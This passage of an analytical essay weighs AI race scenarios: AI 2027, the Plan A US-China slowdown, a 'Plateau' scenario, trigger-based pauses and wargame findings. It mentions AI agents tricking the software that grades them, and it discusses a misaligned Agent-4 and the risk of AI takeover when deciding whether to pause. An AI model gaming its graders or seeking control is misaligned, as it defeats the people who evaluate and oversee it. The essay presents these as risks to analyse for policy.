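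Suppose the United States starts with 70 units of computing power and China with 10, roughly their shares in *AI 2027*. If a treaty lets both grow at the same rate, the United States will keep seven times as much as China. If it lets each add 100 units, the United States will have 170 and China 110. The same inspectors could enforce either rule, but China would have good reason to reject the first, and American hawks would call the second a surrender.

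Plan A deliberately lets others catch up, and argues that the world would be so much richer that everyone could gain. It also rebalances other kinds of strength, such as each country's share of robots. Mowshowitz, who takes the plan seriously but does not endorse it, thinks such large gains make a bargain possible, and notes that many peace treaties looked impossible until they were signed. He cites the lockdowns and huge cash payments of the Covid-19 pandemic as examples of how quickly politics can change.

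These replies explain why China might want a deal better than they explain why Washington would. In the scenario, America is clearly ahead by 2029, and countries bargain most easily when neither side knows who will win. Kokotajlo now suggests that the United States instead regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks this would slow both countries because Chinese progress depends so much on American progress. Regulating first would also make agreement on relative power less urgent, but only while American leaders accepted a shrinking lead.

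A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog suggested another political gap. If voters and officials came to believe in superintelligence, the government might take over the AI companies, which the Defense Production Act might allow. The reader doubted that a government afraid enough of the technology to make a deal with China would leave it in private hands.

### If AI progress stalls

All of these stories assume that superintelligence is coming, but the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a scenario called "Plateau" in which it isn't. In this scenario, models in 2026 still make basic reasoning errors, a shortage of data holds them back, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. American investment stalls. By 2027 Europeans are adapting small, cheap models to their own languages, and by 2029 AI is useful and widespread but not general.

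The Centre for Future Generations says its scenarios are not predictions, and 2026 did not go the way "Plateau" describes. A plateau could still come later, and it would remove the reason to race and most of the danger of losing control. A government that had adopted Plan A would then have restricted its companies and put its chips under foreign inspection for very little benefit. Mowshowitz agrees that adopting Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not going to arrive before 2050.

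Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says he can't tell which of these worlds he lives in. He suggests that supporters and opponents of a slowdown agree now on events that would trigger one, such as unemployment above 25 percent or an extremely severe pandemic. Sceptics could sign because they expect none of these to happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep to the agreement, because people have already ignored many warning signs. The triggers would also have to come early enough. In *AI 2027*, unemployment has risen by only one percentage point when the committee votes.

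### What exercises and stories can show

In tabletop exercises, players make some of the choices that a scenario's author would otherwise make alone. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, played over four years. The people who ran the game found that races were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Sabotage slowed projects but did not stop them in the wargames that Abecassis had seen. In those that Sarma and colleagues cite, players' advice varied with how much warning they expected.

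These results are suggestive, but a game's designers decide how fast AI improves and what sabotage can do, and its players risk nothing. Such exercises are better at revealing options nobody had considered than at estimating how often real leaders would choose them.

Another problem with written scenarios is that detail makes them more convincing but less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is 11 percent. People nonetheless tend to judge more detailed stories as more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The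 second group gave the higher figure, even though its scenario required both an invasion and a break in relations.

*AI 2027* also covers only some of the possible branches. Agent-4 is misaligned in both endings, so a vote to continue looks reckless. The scenario has no ending in which Agent-4 is harmless and the pause gives China the lead with no safety benefit. The committee has to vote without knowing which of these situations it is in.

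Suppose a pause would remove the danger from Agent-4 but carried a 50 percent chance that America would lose its lead, and that losing the lead would be a fifth as bad as an AI takeover. Pausing would then be better if the chance that Agent-4 was misaligned and the quick fixes would fail was above 10 percent. For someone who considered Chinese dominance as bad as a takeover, the threshold would be 50 percent. The story illustrates this disagreement but provides no evidence about how likely misalignment is.

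Plan A has a similar weakness. Richard Ngo, who helped improve it, complained that readers cannot easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, pointed him to a supplement that separates the two.

Scenarios are more useful for finding out what a plan would need. A government that wants the option of a joint slowdown needs equipment to verify it, which Plan A estimates would take one or two years to develop. In *AI 2027*, the memo leaks and the committee votes within the same month, so a government that began developing the equipment after the leak probably wouldn't have it in time for the vote.
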